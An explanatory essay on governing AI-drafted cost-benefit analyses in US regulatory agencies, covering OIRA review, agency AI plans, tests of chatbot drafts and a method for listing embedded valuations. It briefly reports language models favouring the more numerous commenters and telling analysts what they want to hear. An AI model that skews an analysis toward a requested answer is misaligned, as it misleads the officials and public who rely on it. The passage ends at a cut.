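# Governing AI-generated cost-benefit analysis in regulatory agencies

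## What a regulatory impact analysis is and where its values come from

A regulatory impact analysis is the document in which a government agency estimates the costs and benefits of a rule it wants to issue and of the alternatives to it. Most of it is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's gains and losses, in money where possible. United States federal agencies have had to analyse their most important rules in this way since 1981. Many of the effects, such as a slightly lower chance of dying of lung disease or the survival of a species of mussel, have no market price, so the agency has to get a monetary value for them from somewhere else.

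A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes, calculates and codes in response to instructions. It can draft hundreds of pages of a regulatory impact analysis in minutes. Those pages will contain many numbers, and a single unexamined price can determine whether the rule appears worthwhile.

### The parts of the analysis

Circular A-4, issued by the White House budget office, tells agencies how to analyze regulations. The 2003 version is back in force after a 2023 revision that lasted two years. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant federal rules and the analyses behind them, has a shorter guide, a primer called *Regulatory Impact Analysis*. The primer lists nine steps, starting with the reason for regulating.

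Suppose an agency wants to require factories to install ventilation that would cost $1.2 billion this year and prevent ten deaths a year for the next twenty years.

Every effect in the analysis is a difference from a baseline, the agency's best forecast of the world without the rule. The forecast has to allow for population growth, economic growth and changes in the relevant markets. If half the factories would have bought the ventilation anyway, an analyst who ignores this will roughly double the estimates of both the rule's cost and the number of people it saves. The agency then sets a time horizon and chooses alternatives to compare. OIRA asks for at least three options: the preferred one, a stricter one and a laxer one. Where a rule has several distinct provisions, the agency estimates each one's costs and benefits separately, which makes it harder to justify a wasteful provision with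 the benefits of a good one.

The analyst next predicts the effects of each alternative, including effects the rule does not aim at. The primer's example is a fuel-economy standard for light trucks, which also cuts emissions from refineries (an ancillary benefit) and may make the trucks less safe (a countervailing risk). The analyst can express some effects in money, some only as a count, and some only in words. Monetisation converts a count into money. For example, if a rule prevents ten deaths a year and each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $100 million a year.

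Costs often fall early and benefits late. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the analyst reduces future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Adding up the discounted amounts gives the net present value, or NPV:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year of the analysis. A positive NPV means that benefits exceed costs, given the assumptions used. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, a memorandum written as OIRA's acting head, Clark (2025) tells agencies to summarise their results at 7 percent and 3 percent and to show the undiscounted amounts for each year. For the ventilation rule, with the cost in year 0 and the benefits in years 1 to 20, the net benefits are as follows.

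| Value of preventing one death | NPV at 3 percent | NPV at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | −$10 million | −$352 million |
| $10 million | +$288 million | −$141 million |
| $12 million | +$585 million | +$71 million |

All six results are based on the same factories, ventilation and ten deaths a year, and the rule passes in three of them. Its break-even value, the price per prevented death at which benefits equal costs, is about $8.1 million at a 3 percent discount rate and $11.3 million at 7 percent.

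The formula leaves out any effect without a number. If the ventilation also spares workers a chronic cough but the analyst describes the cough only in words, that benefit adds nothing to the sum. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that the budget office examined 30 major rules from fiscal year 2023, excluding those that mainly transfer federal money, and found that 36.7 percent did not quantify either costs or benefits. The article quotes Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of the University of Chicago, who argue that such gaps may cause too much regulation as well as too little, since an agency can rely on unpriced benefits without knowing whether they exceed the known costs. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, makes the opposite complaint about repeals, faulting the Trump administration's agencies for overlooking key benefits of the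 regulations they are rolling back. An omission can therefore tilt an analysis in either direction. Like the prices and the discount rate, it is an embedded valuation, which means any number, default or omission in an analysis that fixes how much one effect counts against another.

The analyst must also show how uncertain the result is, for instance by attaching probabilities to the predicted effects. Circular A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of this uncertainty once a rule's effects exceed $1 billion. If an analysis reports positive net benefits but the agency cannot identify any market failure for the rule to correct, Clark suspects missing categories of cost, poor methods or data, or implausible assumptions. This check will catch some errors, but not a wrong price in the analysis of a rule that addresses a real market failure.

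### Who can change a number on the way to court

President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 first required cost-benefit analysis of important rules in 1981. President Clinton replaced it with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which still governs the process. It requires some assessment of costs and benefits for every significant rule. The fullest analysis, which quantifies effects and compares alternatives, is required mainly for rules that may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Shrader and Mechanick (2026), in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, note that later presidents of both parties kept the requirement.

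Agency staff write the rule and its analysis at the same time. They may adopt a published cost-benefit analysis almost whole, borrow a single figure from one, or estimate the figure themselves. At this stage, anyone from the analyst to the head of the agency can change a number. In a memorandum, Clark asks each newly covered agency to name a senior official, ideally a career civil servant, to check the draft against Circular A-4 before it leaves the agency. A second official, usually a political appointee, can approve policy positions for the agency.

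The draft then goes to OIRA, which has up to 90 days to review it and can get extensions. OIRA's economists, other agencies and White House policy offices read the draft and send comments. Formally, only the agency edits the analysis in response. But OIRA can return a draft because the analysis is inadequate or because the rule does not fit the President's priorities, and the agency normally cannot publish until the review ends. The agency therefore has reason to take seriously a request from OIRA to revisit a price. If the agency and OIRA cannot agree, the President decides, or the Vice President does at the President's request. Companies and advocacy groups can ask to meet with OIRA during the review and present their own figures, which the government may disregard.

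How much of this the public can reconstruct afterwards is less clear than it should be. The 1993 White House order requires the agency to identify the substantive changes it made after sending the draft to OIRA, and to mark those that OIRA suggested. It also requires OIRA to release all documents the two exchanged. According to Clark, however, OIRA generally treats these documents as confidential and, on request, provides only the agency's first draft and the written correspondence between senior officials. An outsider who compares the first draft with the published version can see that a price changed, but may find it much harder to learn why.

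After OIRA finishes its review, the agency publishes the proposed rule and invites public comments. Shrader and Mechanick give 30 days as the usual minimum, although the 1993 order says that most rules should get at least 60. Commenters can show that the agency overlooked or misread a study, but they cannot change a number themselves. Their comments become part of the evidence in any later lawsuit. The agency responds to the comments, revises the rule and the analysis where it sees reason to, and sends both through OIRA again before publishing the final rule.

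Courts review the rule last. They uphold or reject it, usually after asking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its choice rationally, but they do not correct the prices in the analysis. Nobody can sue merely because an agency broke Executive Order 12866, since section 10 of the order creates no enforceable right. A challenger has to rely on a statute, such as the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 or the law that authorised the rule. The analysis still matters in court because agencies cite it to justify their decisions. Shrader and Mechanick cite a 2025 study by Carrigan and colleagues in which rules with better analyses were more likely to survive a legal challenge. This correlation may not be causal, since agencies that are careful with their economics are probably careful with their legal work too.

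Statutes also differ on whether the agency may act on the comparison. Some require it to weigh costs, as the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). The Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before deciding that it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. Clark reads the case more broadly, as a default rule for federal rulemaking. Other statutes forbid the agency to consider cost, and in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) the Court held that the Clean Air Act does so for national air quality standards. OIRA generally expects an analysis even then, so that the public can see the likely consequences. A bad price in such an analysis misleads readers, but the agency cannot lawfully use it to set the standard.

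Until 2025, White House review did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had partly insulated from the President. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended the review to them in February of that year. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now send significant rules to OIRA. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy is exempt, but its regulation of banks is not. Clark's memorandum, dated April 17, 2025, gave the agencies until April 21 to comply in full. More agencies must therefore produce analyses that meet White House requirements, and Shrader and Mechanick warn that cuts to staff, data and budgets may make good ones harder to produce. Agencies in that position will find tools that can draft an analysis in minutes attractive.

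### Estimates and valuations

The ventilation analysis multiplies a factual estimate by a valuation. The estimate is that the rule prevents ten deaths a year, and epidemiologists can look for evidence against it before and after the rule takes effect. The valuation is that preventing a death is worth $10 million, which data on lung disease cannot confirm or refute. Preventing ten deaths valued at $8 million each and preventing eight valued at $10 million each both give a benefit of $80 million a year, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it is low because the agency expects to prevent fewer deaths or because it places a lower value on preventing each one.

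Economists usually base valuations on willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain an improvement or avoid a harm. Someone who would pay at most $30 a month for a quieter street has a willingness to pay of $30 a month. For risks of death, agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk, divided by the size of that reduction.

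Use value is what people would pay to use something, such as the $60 an angler would give up for a day on a clean river. Non-use value is what people would pay for something to exist, or to pass it on to others, even if they never use it. For example, a woman in Ohio might give $10 a year to keep alive a whale population off Alaska that she will never see. The angler's behaviour gives economists some evidence of the river's value to him, such as the petrol he buys to get there. They have almost no such evidence for the woman, so they mostly have to rely on surveys that ask about hypothetical choices.

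Agencies often lack the time and money for new studies. They may then turn to benefit transfer, which means applying a value from one study or place to a different rule or place. If economists found that anglers in Colorado would pay $60 for a day's fishing, an agency might use $60 for a river in Maine. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar the rivers, fish and anglers are. The rules of evidence are of limited help in judging this. Shrader and Mechanick point out that agencies are instructed to prefer peer-reviewed publications regardless of their rigour, so a weak published study can outweigh a strong working paper.

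Estimates and valuations partly overlap. A study can measure, well or badly, what people would pay for an effect, but treating that amount as what the effect is worth is a value judgement. Many people reject that judgement, partly because a rich person can pay more than a poor one for the same relief. Shrader and Mechanick quote Adler and Posner, who wrote in 1999 that many law professors, economists and philosophers thought cost-benefit analysis produced no morally relevant information. The usual reply is that an agency implicitly puts a price on a life even when it states no figure, and that stating one at least lets other people argue with it. If the agency adopts the ventilation rule without putting a figure on a life, factories still spend $6 million, before discounting, for each death the rule prevents.

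### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. In training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model assigns a high probability to the token that comes next in real text. Further training makes it better at following instructions. When an analyst types a request, the software calculates a probability for every token it could produce next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

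The model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different numbers. Suppose a draft has reached the words "we value each prevented death at" and a dollar sign, and the model assigns a 60 percent probability to 11 as the next token and 25 percent to 8. About one run in four will put the value at $8 million or a little more. Each later token depends on the text before it, so the benefit totals and the summary in that draft will tend to agree with the 8, and the document will look consistent.

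Users can often set the software to always choose the most probable token. This removes most of the variation between identical requests, though small differences in hardware arithmetic can still change the output. It doesn't reduce the variation caused by rewording the request, attaching another document or moving to a newer version of the model. Current models also search for sources and run code, so the arithmetic may be exact and the price may come from a real table. But which table the model uses, and whether it fits the rule, still depend on the same process of choosing tokens.

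In its primer, OIRA asks agencies to document their assumptions and methods so that a qualified outsider could understand and reproduce the analysis. A spreadsheet meets this standard if the agency publishes it with its inputs. An AI model may not produce the same price from one run to the next, so the agency needs a study or an official figure that supports the price independently of the model.

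## Deciding which parts of the analysis a model may draft

Federal agencies already use language models in rulemaking, mostly to sort public comments, and some plan to use them to draft whole rules. There is no public record of a model drafting a regulatory impact analysis, so an agency that wants to try this has no precedent to follow when deciding which parts of the work to hand over.

### What agencies do now and what they plan

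GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in July 2025 that selected agencies had increased their use of generative AI about nine-fold between 2023 and 2024. Little of the documented use in rulemaking involves economic analysis. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department's published plans describe AI agents that do similar work.

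National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) counts 82 entries in the Environmental Protection Agency's list of AI uses for 2025 and calls practical adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many entries cover scheduling, comparing documents or helpdesk chat. One regional office is trying out a generative model that summarises comments and drafts replies. Another tool, already in use, ranks scientific papers for review when the agency revises its national air quality standards. The agency doesn't class that tool as high-impact. But if staff never get to a low-ranked paper on, say, asthma, the effect it describes may be left out of the analysis and so not be given a monetary value.

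The Office of Advocacy in the Small Business Administration presses other agencies to take account of small firms. *Modernizing Federal Text Analysis* (Mulligan, 2025) reproduces the standing instructions behind several of the office's AI tools. Under one of them, a model must rate sentences as true, false or uncertain and attach a confidence score between 0 and 1. *A Voice for Small Business* (Mulligan, 2026), which is testimony to Congress, also lists "AI review of rules" among the office's capacities but does not describe it. The office also has a tool called Sextant, which its website lists as a source of small-business data.

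The Transportation Department has the most ambitious drafting plan. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should take no more than 20 minutes to draft and could go from idea to OIRA in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. These are targets and sales claims, and nobody has published measurements to support them. The only concrete use ProPublica found was an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule, which a staff member briefed on it said the department had drafted with AI.

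Other tools look for rules to repeal. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up in 2025, claimed that its tool could help remove half of all federal regulations. DOGE had disbanded by the time Aida wrote *Ticking the Boxes*. In early 2026, a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, noted that OIRA had yet to receive an expected wave of rules to review. DOGE associates at the housing department also built SweetREX, which picks out provisions that no statute requires. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the project, warns that SweetREX could also draft proposed and final rules, leaving people at the agency to approve them. Accounts conflict on whether SweetREX is in use. The Center for Progressive Reform describes its use at the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, while *Don't Believe the Hype*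 (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, says it has not yet launched.

Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of the state's regulations to find provisions that conflict with statutes, repeat one another or could be simpler. These tools search legal text for passages to cut. Repealing a significant rule also calls for an estimate of the benefits people will lose, and the legal text doesn't contain that information.

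Skerry discusses impact analysis only as something agencies might do with AI, which is weak evidence that none has done it. She also reports that the government has declined to disclose details of SweetREX, and that two groups went to court in October 2025 for records about AI in rulemaking. An analyst could have used a chatbot to draft twenty pages of an impact analysis without anyone outside the agency knowing.

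### Two tests of the work

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, Raso (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write a final rule from a Transportation Department proposal on refunds for delayed baggage and all the substantive comments on it. He compared the draft with the rule the department had issued. The draft had the right format but skipped some issues and barely explained its choices.

Claude's draft also favored the airlines. The department's rule requires a refund if a bag arrives more than 12 hours after a domestic flight. The draft gave airlines 18 hours, counted from when the passenger reported the bag missing. Airlines had sent 14 of the roughly 29 comments, and consumer groups had sent four. When Raso supplied only the comments of two airline associations and two consumer groups, the next draft went back to 12 hours, counted from when the passenger could leave the plane.

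Raso suspects that the model responded to the number of comments on each side more than to their arguments. But he reports only one draft for each set of comments, and two drafts can differ by chance. Repeating each request twenty times would have shown whether the pattern was real. If it was, a model might do the same with prices, choosing a value that many mediocre studies repeat over the value from the one good study.

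Raso's assessment of the draft's quality is now out of date because he could upload only five files at a time, while models in late 2026 can handle far more material, write at much greater length and run their own calculations. The Transportation Department's demonstration in December 2025 was more recent but much less careful. The presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, though one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Neither Raso nor the presenter asked for an impact analysis.

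A test at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, came closer to economic analysis. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours a company would need to comply with each of three rules. The table gives their first-year estimates in hours per company.

| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
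|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department, reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. The first-year figures only partly support this, because ChatGPT's estimates were below the official number for the Commerce rule and mostly below the one for automated decisions. But all three chatbots estimated later yearly costs for the California rules that were above the official range.

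Nobody measured these hours. Rinehart calculated the figure of 333 by dividing the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year by 15, but the department's estimate was for "between zero and 15 companies". With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer. With 13, each would spend 385, close to Grok's. The total is also doubtful. Three trade associations told the department that it was far too low, and Rinehart notes that agencies often rely on their analysts' personal judgement for such figures. He cites a 2018 GAO review in which one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

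The chatbots had even less evidence. The Commerce rule was only a proposal, so no company had yet complied with it, and no text in their training data could record how long compliance took. They produced plausible numbers from writing about other rules and from the role in the prompt, and a prompt about the only lawyer at a small start-up might well have produced different ones. Agreement among the chatbots is weak evidence, since they learned from much of the same text. A true answer would have to come from the time sheets of companies that had complied, but those will probably never exist because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

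### Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of doing

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes that agencies not use a model's output when checking it would take about as much effort as doing the work themselves, or more. His example is a lawyer who can readily check a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision. Checking that the rule is consistent with all relevant decisions is much harder, because the lawyer would have to find and read them all.

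In terms of time, the agency saves

D − (P + V)

where D is the hours its staff would need to do the task, P the hours they spend instructing the model, and V the hours a proper check takes. If D is 40, P is 2 and V is 10, the agency saves 28 hours. If V is 45, it loses seven. In practice staff with a deadline will probably not spend the 45 hours, and the agency will record a saving while publishing work that no one has properly checked. Ascher adds that the review should be more demanding where a mistake would do more harm.

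Skerry thinks the drawbacks of having a model draft the analysis nearly always outweigh the benefits. Staff would have to verify every item the model relied on and then look for what it had missed, which she thinks would probably take longer than having experts do the work from the start. Her view is too pessimistic for some tasks in an impact analysis and about right for others.

Code and arithmetic are the easiest parts to check. For the ventilation rule in the previous section, an analyst can recalculate all six net present values in a spreadsheet in a few minutes, or set the benefits to zero and see whether the program returns a loss of exactly $1.2 billion. Rinehart's article contains errors that a reader can find with a calculator and no knowledge of privacy law. It puts the ten-year discounted cost of California's risk-assessment rule at $4.4 billion to $7 billion, based on the state's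 own figures of $207 million for the first year and $31 million to $62 million for each later year. Those figures add up to less than $0.8 billion even before discounting. The published total is about ten times too high, and so is the one for automated decisions.

Such checks can miss value judgments in the code. If a program replaces every missing benefit with zero, its totals will still add up, even though entering zero treats those benefits as worthless. Someone has to read the code for such choices as well as test its results.

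When a model drafts a literature search, staff can confirm that a study exists and reports the number in the draft in perhaps a quarter of an hour, much less time than it takes to find a good study. To confirm that the model has missed nothing important, they have to search again. For summaries of public comments, Ascher suggests trying the model on a past rule and comparing the result with the agency's own work, and the same method would suit literature searches. Until a model has passed such a test, an agency can let it add studies to the reading list but not remove any. Where a tool ranks papers, staff can read a random sample from the bottom of the ranking and count how many belonged at the top.

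Whether a model may draft a cost estimate depends on where the number comes from. An analyst can check a model's estimate of $14,000 for an industrial fan by telephoning two suppliers. But the only real way to check an estimate that compliance takes 1,140 hours is to ask companies, which was the original task. Rinehart calls his chatbot estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. That is a reasonable use, since a threefold gap between a model's figure and the agency's is a good reason to collect data. He hopes that simulated companies might one day replace analysts' guesses, and points to work by Park and colleagues that simulated the attitudes of 1,052 real people. Those simulations started from interviews with each person, so an agency that wanted simulated companies of similar quality would presumably have to interview companies first. Even without data, a model can help by listing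 kinds of cost the analyst may have forgotten, such as lost production while workers install the fans.

The choice of values is the part least suited to drafting by a model, because checking the choice takes as much work as making it. An analyst can confirm in a minute that $10 million per prevented death matches the cited table. To confirm that it is the right value for this rule, she has to read the competing studies, compare the people in them with the factory workers, and decide what the agency is prepared to defend. A model can help by listing the candidate values with their sources and the main objection to each. An official the agency names should then choose one and write down why, before anyone sees which choice makes the rule pass.

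The wording of the request also matters. Ascher warns that models tend to give users the answers they want to hear and will produce weak but presentable arguments on request. An analyst who asks for evidence in favour of $8 million is likely to get some, but may get a different list by asking which values the literature supports. Ascher therefore wants reviewers to see the prompts alongside the output.

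When staff have already settled the numbers, they can quickly check a model's summary line by line against the tables it describes. The errors to look for are small changes of meaning, such as "we could not estimate this benefit" in the body becoming "negligible benefits" in the summary. Having a model draft the text before the numbers are settled is riskier. Ascher quotes the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An economist who has to explain in her own words why a value from Colorado fits Maine may discover that it doesn't. Agencies would do well to have staff explain their own choices, and let a model draft the descriptions of methods and the plain-English summary.

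### What reviewers miss, and how much they can read

All of this assumes that people check properly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and Ascher argues that the polish and confidence of model prose encourage it. He offers no experimental evidence, but there is some from medicine. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

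Economists reading a draft have more time than a radiologist and can look up the sources. But a biopsy can reveal a radiologist's error, whereas a doubtful price may never be tested that way. One easy precaution the experiment suggests is to have the reviewer write down her own value, or at least a range, before she sees the model's. The experiment also suggests that seniority gives only partial protection.

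Using a second model as the checker helps less than it might seem to. Under the small-business office's fact-checking prompt, the model gets a list of sentences to judge against "widely accepted, verifiable knowledge as of 2025". It doesn't get the studies the sentences rely on, and it is allowed to leave a source's web address blank. The model also generates the confidence score, so a score of 0.9 is informative only if the office has checked a few hundred such verdicts and found about 90 percent of them correct. Mulligan writes that putting scores and explanations in separate fields makes the model's reasoning transparent. Separate fields make the output easier to sort, but the explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the score. The scheme also has no category, except perhaps "uncertain", for a sentence such as "the survival of this mussel is worth $3 per household".

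Outside experts would be better placed to catch a bad value, but the rules don't guarantee that they will see it. The White House budget office's 2004 peer review bulletin requires agencies to send influential scientific information to independent reviewers before publishing it, but exempts impact analyses that go through OIRA. The exemption doesn't cover the data and analytical models those analyses rely on, so an agency may need outside review of a computer model of lung disease but not of the chapter that puts a price on the disease. The bulletin was not written with language models in mind, and it is unclear whether one that supplied an estimate would count as an analytical model. An agency can still choose to send the valuations out for review, which would be worth the expense for a rule that passes at $12 million and fails at $10 million.

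Staff time limits how much a model can usefully produce. If an impact analysis contains 400 figures and factual claims, and each takes 15 minutes to check carefully, the whole analysis takes 100 hours to check. Five economists who can each spare 30 hours a week could check three analyses in two weeks. A model that needs 20 minutes per draft could produce those three in an hour, and any further drafts would wait for review or be released unchecked. Ascher also argues that an agency should generate only as much text as its people can evaluate.

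The Transportation Department now has fewer people to check drafts. ProPublica reports that the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office. OIRA has also shortened its review of some deregulatory rules, so it is less likely to catch mistakes that the remaining staff miss. The department can meet a 30-day timetable only if it skips most of the checking.

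### Whether more analysis means better decisions

Whittington (2025), in *Designing a national benefit–cost analysis system*, argues for giving AI a larger role. Few countries routinely analyse the benefits and costs of their public investments and regulations, and he blames the poor quality of many existing analyses on a lack of qualified analysts, excessive optimism and deliberate distortion. Generative AI could first take over routine jobs such as checking spreadsheets, searching the literature and reviewing drafts. Later, a dedicated chatbot trained on past analyses, official guidance and the scholarly literature might produce a better analysis than a government team, with people needed mainly to request and review it. Whittington calls this possibility "admittedly speculative".

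His argument is strongest for poorer countries choosing among projects with very large returns. He cites published estimates of $33 in benefits for each dollar spent on agricultural research and $65 for each dollar spent on certain teaching methods. If a chatbot got the cost of the teaching programme wrong by half, it would still be an excellent investment. Chile mainly checks whether a project clears a minimum rate of return, and rough estimates are often enough for that. For the ventilation rule, however, a model would reverse the result at a 3 percent discount rate if it used $8 million per prevented death where the agency would have used $10 million.

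Whittington also counts the search for updated "key model parameters" among the routine tasks. The search is routine, but one of those parameters is the value of preventing a death, and choosing that value is not routine. A chatbot trained on past analyses would tend to return the values analysts have used most often and repeat the optimism Whittington finds in their work. He thinks developers could train it to avoid that optimism, but they would need records of how projects turned out, which governments seldom collect.

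Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is hopeful for a different reason. He has argued that AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine. Broughel (2026) replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that Caputo describes how government produces its decisions but leaves out what officials want. Broughel argues that an agency may not have used the reasoning it displays, and that if officials' incentives stay the same, better tools may produce better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

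In a reply printed with Broughel's essay, Caputo concedes that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he expects that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to examine agency decisions directly.

Neither Broughel nor Caputo has experimental evidence. On the choice of prices, Broughel's worry seems better founded for now. An official who wants the ventilation rule to pass at a 7 percent discount rate needs a value above $11.3 million per prevented death. An economist used to need several days to find respectable support for $12 million, and might have objected. A model can assemble the citations in minutes, with less chance of an objection. Caputo's remedy could counter this, because an opponent with the agency's spreadsheet and her own model could recalculate the rule's net benefits at every price in the literature just as quickly. But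 she would first have to know which prices the analysis contains, including any that came in with a block of code or a summary without anyone at the agency choosing them.

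## Finding every valuation in a draft

An agency can find the valuations embedded in a draft by making an inventory that lists each one with its origin and its effect on the result. The economist who makes the inventory needs the draft, the code and spreadsheets behind it, and the studies it cites. The method is easiest to follow on a rule small enough to work out by hand.

### A worked example

Suppose factories release a toxic metal into a wetland. A rule that stops them would cost $300 million now, prevent 30 deaths ten years from now, and protect the wetland starting today. Ten million households would each pay $6 once to know that the wetland survives, though most will never see it. That $6 is a non-use value. All amounts are in today's dollars, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) stays the same over the ten years.

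The agency asks a language model to draft the analysis. The model uses a VSL of $13.7 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. It describes the wetland in a warm paragraph and gives it no price. The calculation in the draft has three steps:

30 deaths × $13.7 million = $411 million, in year 10

$411 million ÷ 1.03¹⁰ = $411 million ÷ 1.344 = $306 million today

$306 million − $300 million = +$6 million

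The rule passes by a small margin, and the discount rate alone can change that.

| Discount rate | Divide $411 million by | Value today | Net benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.219 | $337 million | +$37 million |
| 3 percent | 1.344 | $306 million | +$6 million |
| 7 percent | 1.967 | $209 million | −$91 million |

Suppose instead that the model had used a VSL of $11 million. The 30 deaths come to $330 million in year 10, or $246 million today at 3 percent, and the rule fails by $54 million. The wetland is worth 10 million × $6 = $60 million, with no discounting because the households get what they value now. Adding it brings net benefits back to +$6 million. A draft with a high VSL and no wetland therefore gives the same total, to the nearest million, as one with a lower VSL and the wetland, so an official who reads only the summary can't tell which draft she is approving.

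### Five places to look

Stated prices are the easiest to find. Searching the text and tables for dollar signs, percentages and the word "per" will turn up most of them. The economist should copy the whole unit along with the number, because a small error in the unit can outweigh everything else in the analysis. If a draft changed $6 per household to $6 per household per year for ten years, starting now, the wetland's value at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from $60 million to about $527 million. Some prices have no dollar sign. A table that scores each option from 1 to 5 for health and again for nature, then adds the scores, makes a point of health worth the same as a point of nature.

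Code and spreadsheets contain values that don't appear in the text. In Python, "range(10)" produces the years 0 to 9. If a model writes this for a ten-year analysis of the wetland rule, the program will omit year 10, when all 30 prevented deaths occur, and report a loss of $300 million without raising an error. Holding the VSL constant, as the example does by default, is also a choice. If the VSL grew by 1 percent a year, the draft's net benefits would be $38 million instead of $6 million. To find such values, the economist lists every constant, default setting and blank cell, changes them one by one, and checks whether the total changes.

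A third group of valuations comes from the studies a draft cites, since a borrowed figure often depends on other valuation choices. If the draft values a tonne of air pollution at $200 because an earlier analysis did, it has also borrowed that analysis's VSL and discount rate, and may therefore value deaths from pollution differently from deaths from other causes. The economist has to read the earlier analysis to find this out.

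Picking one study from several is also a choice. Niskanen Center's *EPA’s deregulatory claim doesn’t survive its own cost-benefit analysis* describes a recent case in which the Environmental Protection Agency cited six studies of how much of a car's future fuel costs buyers consider when choosing it. The estimates ranged from 16 percent to 101 percent, and the agency relied on research that put the figure at about 22 percent. A car that saves $100 a year in fuel for eight years provides savings worth about $600 today at a 7 percent discount rate. A buyer who considers 22 percent of that would pay about $130 more for the car. An analyst who thinks the buyer knows what he wants may count a benefit of $130, while one who thinks the buyer is overlooking real savings may count the full $600. The 22 percent is a factual estimate, but deciding how to use it is a valuation, and an inventory needs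 an entry for each.

A valuation also depends on whose gains are counted and for how long. The example counts all ten million households in the region that would pay something for the wetland. If the draft counted only the two million in the surrounding state, the wetland would be worth $12 million. A model may make this choice without any sign of it in the draft, for instance by using the state's population because the first document it opened was a state report. The last year of the analysis matters just as much for a rule whose benefits arrive late.

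Searching a draft for numbers will miss any effect the draft doesn't quantify. To find these, the economist needs a separate list of everything the rule might do, preferably one she wrote before reading the draft. She can take effects from the analyses of similar rules and from public comments, then mark whether the draft values each one in money, counts it, describes it in words, or omits it. A model may add to this list but shouldn't remove anything from it.

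### What to record

Each entry needs the value, its unit, its dollar year (the year whose prices the figure uses), its source, the person who chose it, and how changing the value would affect the result. For the model's draft of the wetland rule, the main entries might look like this.

| Entry | Value and unit | Dollar year | Source | Who chose it | Net benefits if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
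| VSL | $13.7 million per prevented death | Current | Agency guidance | Model; no one has confirmed it | −$54 million at $11 million |
| Growth of VSL | 0 percent a year | None | Default in code | Nobody | +$38 million at 1 percent |
| Discount rate | 3 percent a year | None | Circular A-4 | Agency economist | +$37 million at 2 percent; −$91 million at 7 percent |
| Last year counted | Year 10 | None | Code | Model | −$300 million if it is year 9 |
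| Wetland | No price | None | None | Nobody | +$66 million at $6 per household |
| Households counted | 10 million | None | Census | Model | No effect until the wetland has a price |

The entries marked "nobody" need attention first. Someone with authority should adopt or replace each value and record their name beside the decision. The last column should stay blank until then, so that nobody chooses a value because of the result it produces.

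A second economist can test the list by using it and the factual estimates to calculate the draft's net benefits without looking at the code. If she gets −$300 million where the draft has +$6 million, one of them has the wrong final year. If the totals match, the list probably contains every price that affects the total. The test can't reveal an effect missing from both the draft and the list, which is why the separate list of effects matters.

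A draft may have hundreds of entries. The economist can sort them by the last column and spend most of her time on those that could change the agency's choice between alternatives. She should be careful about dismissing entries with moderate effects, because several of them may shift the result in the same direction.

### When an effect has no price

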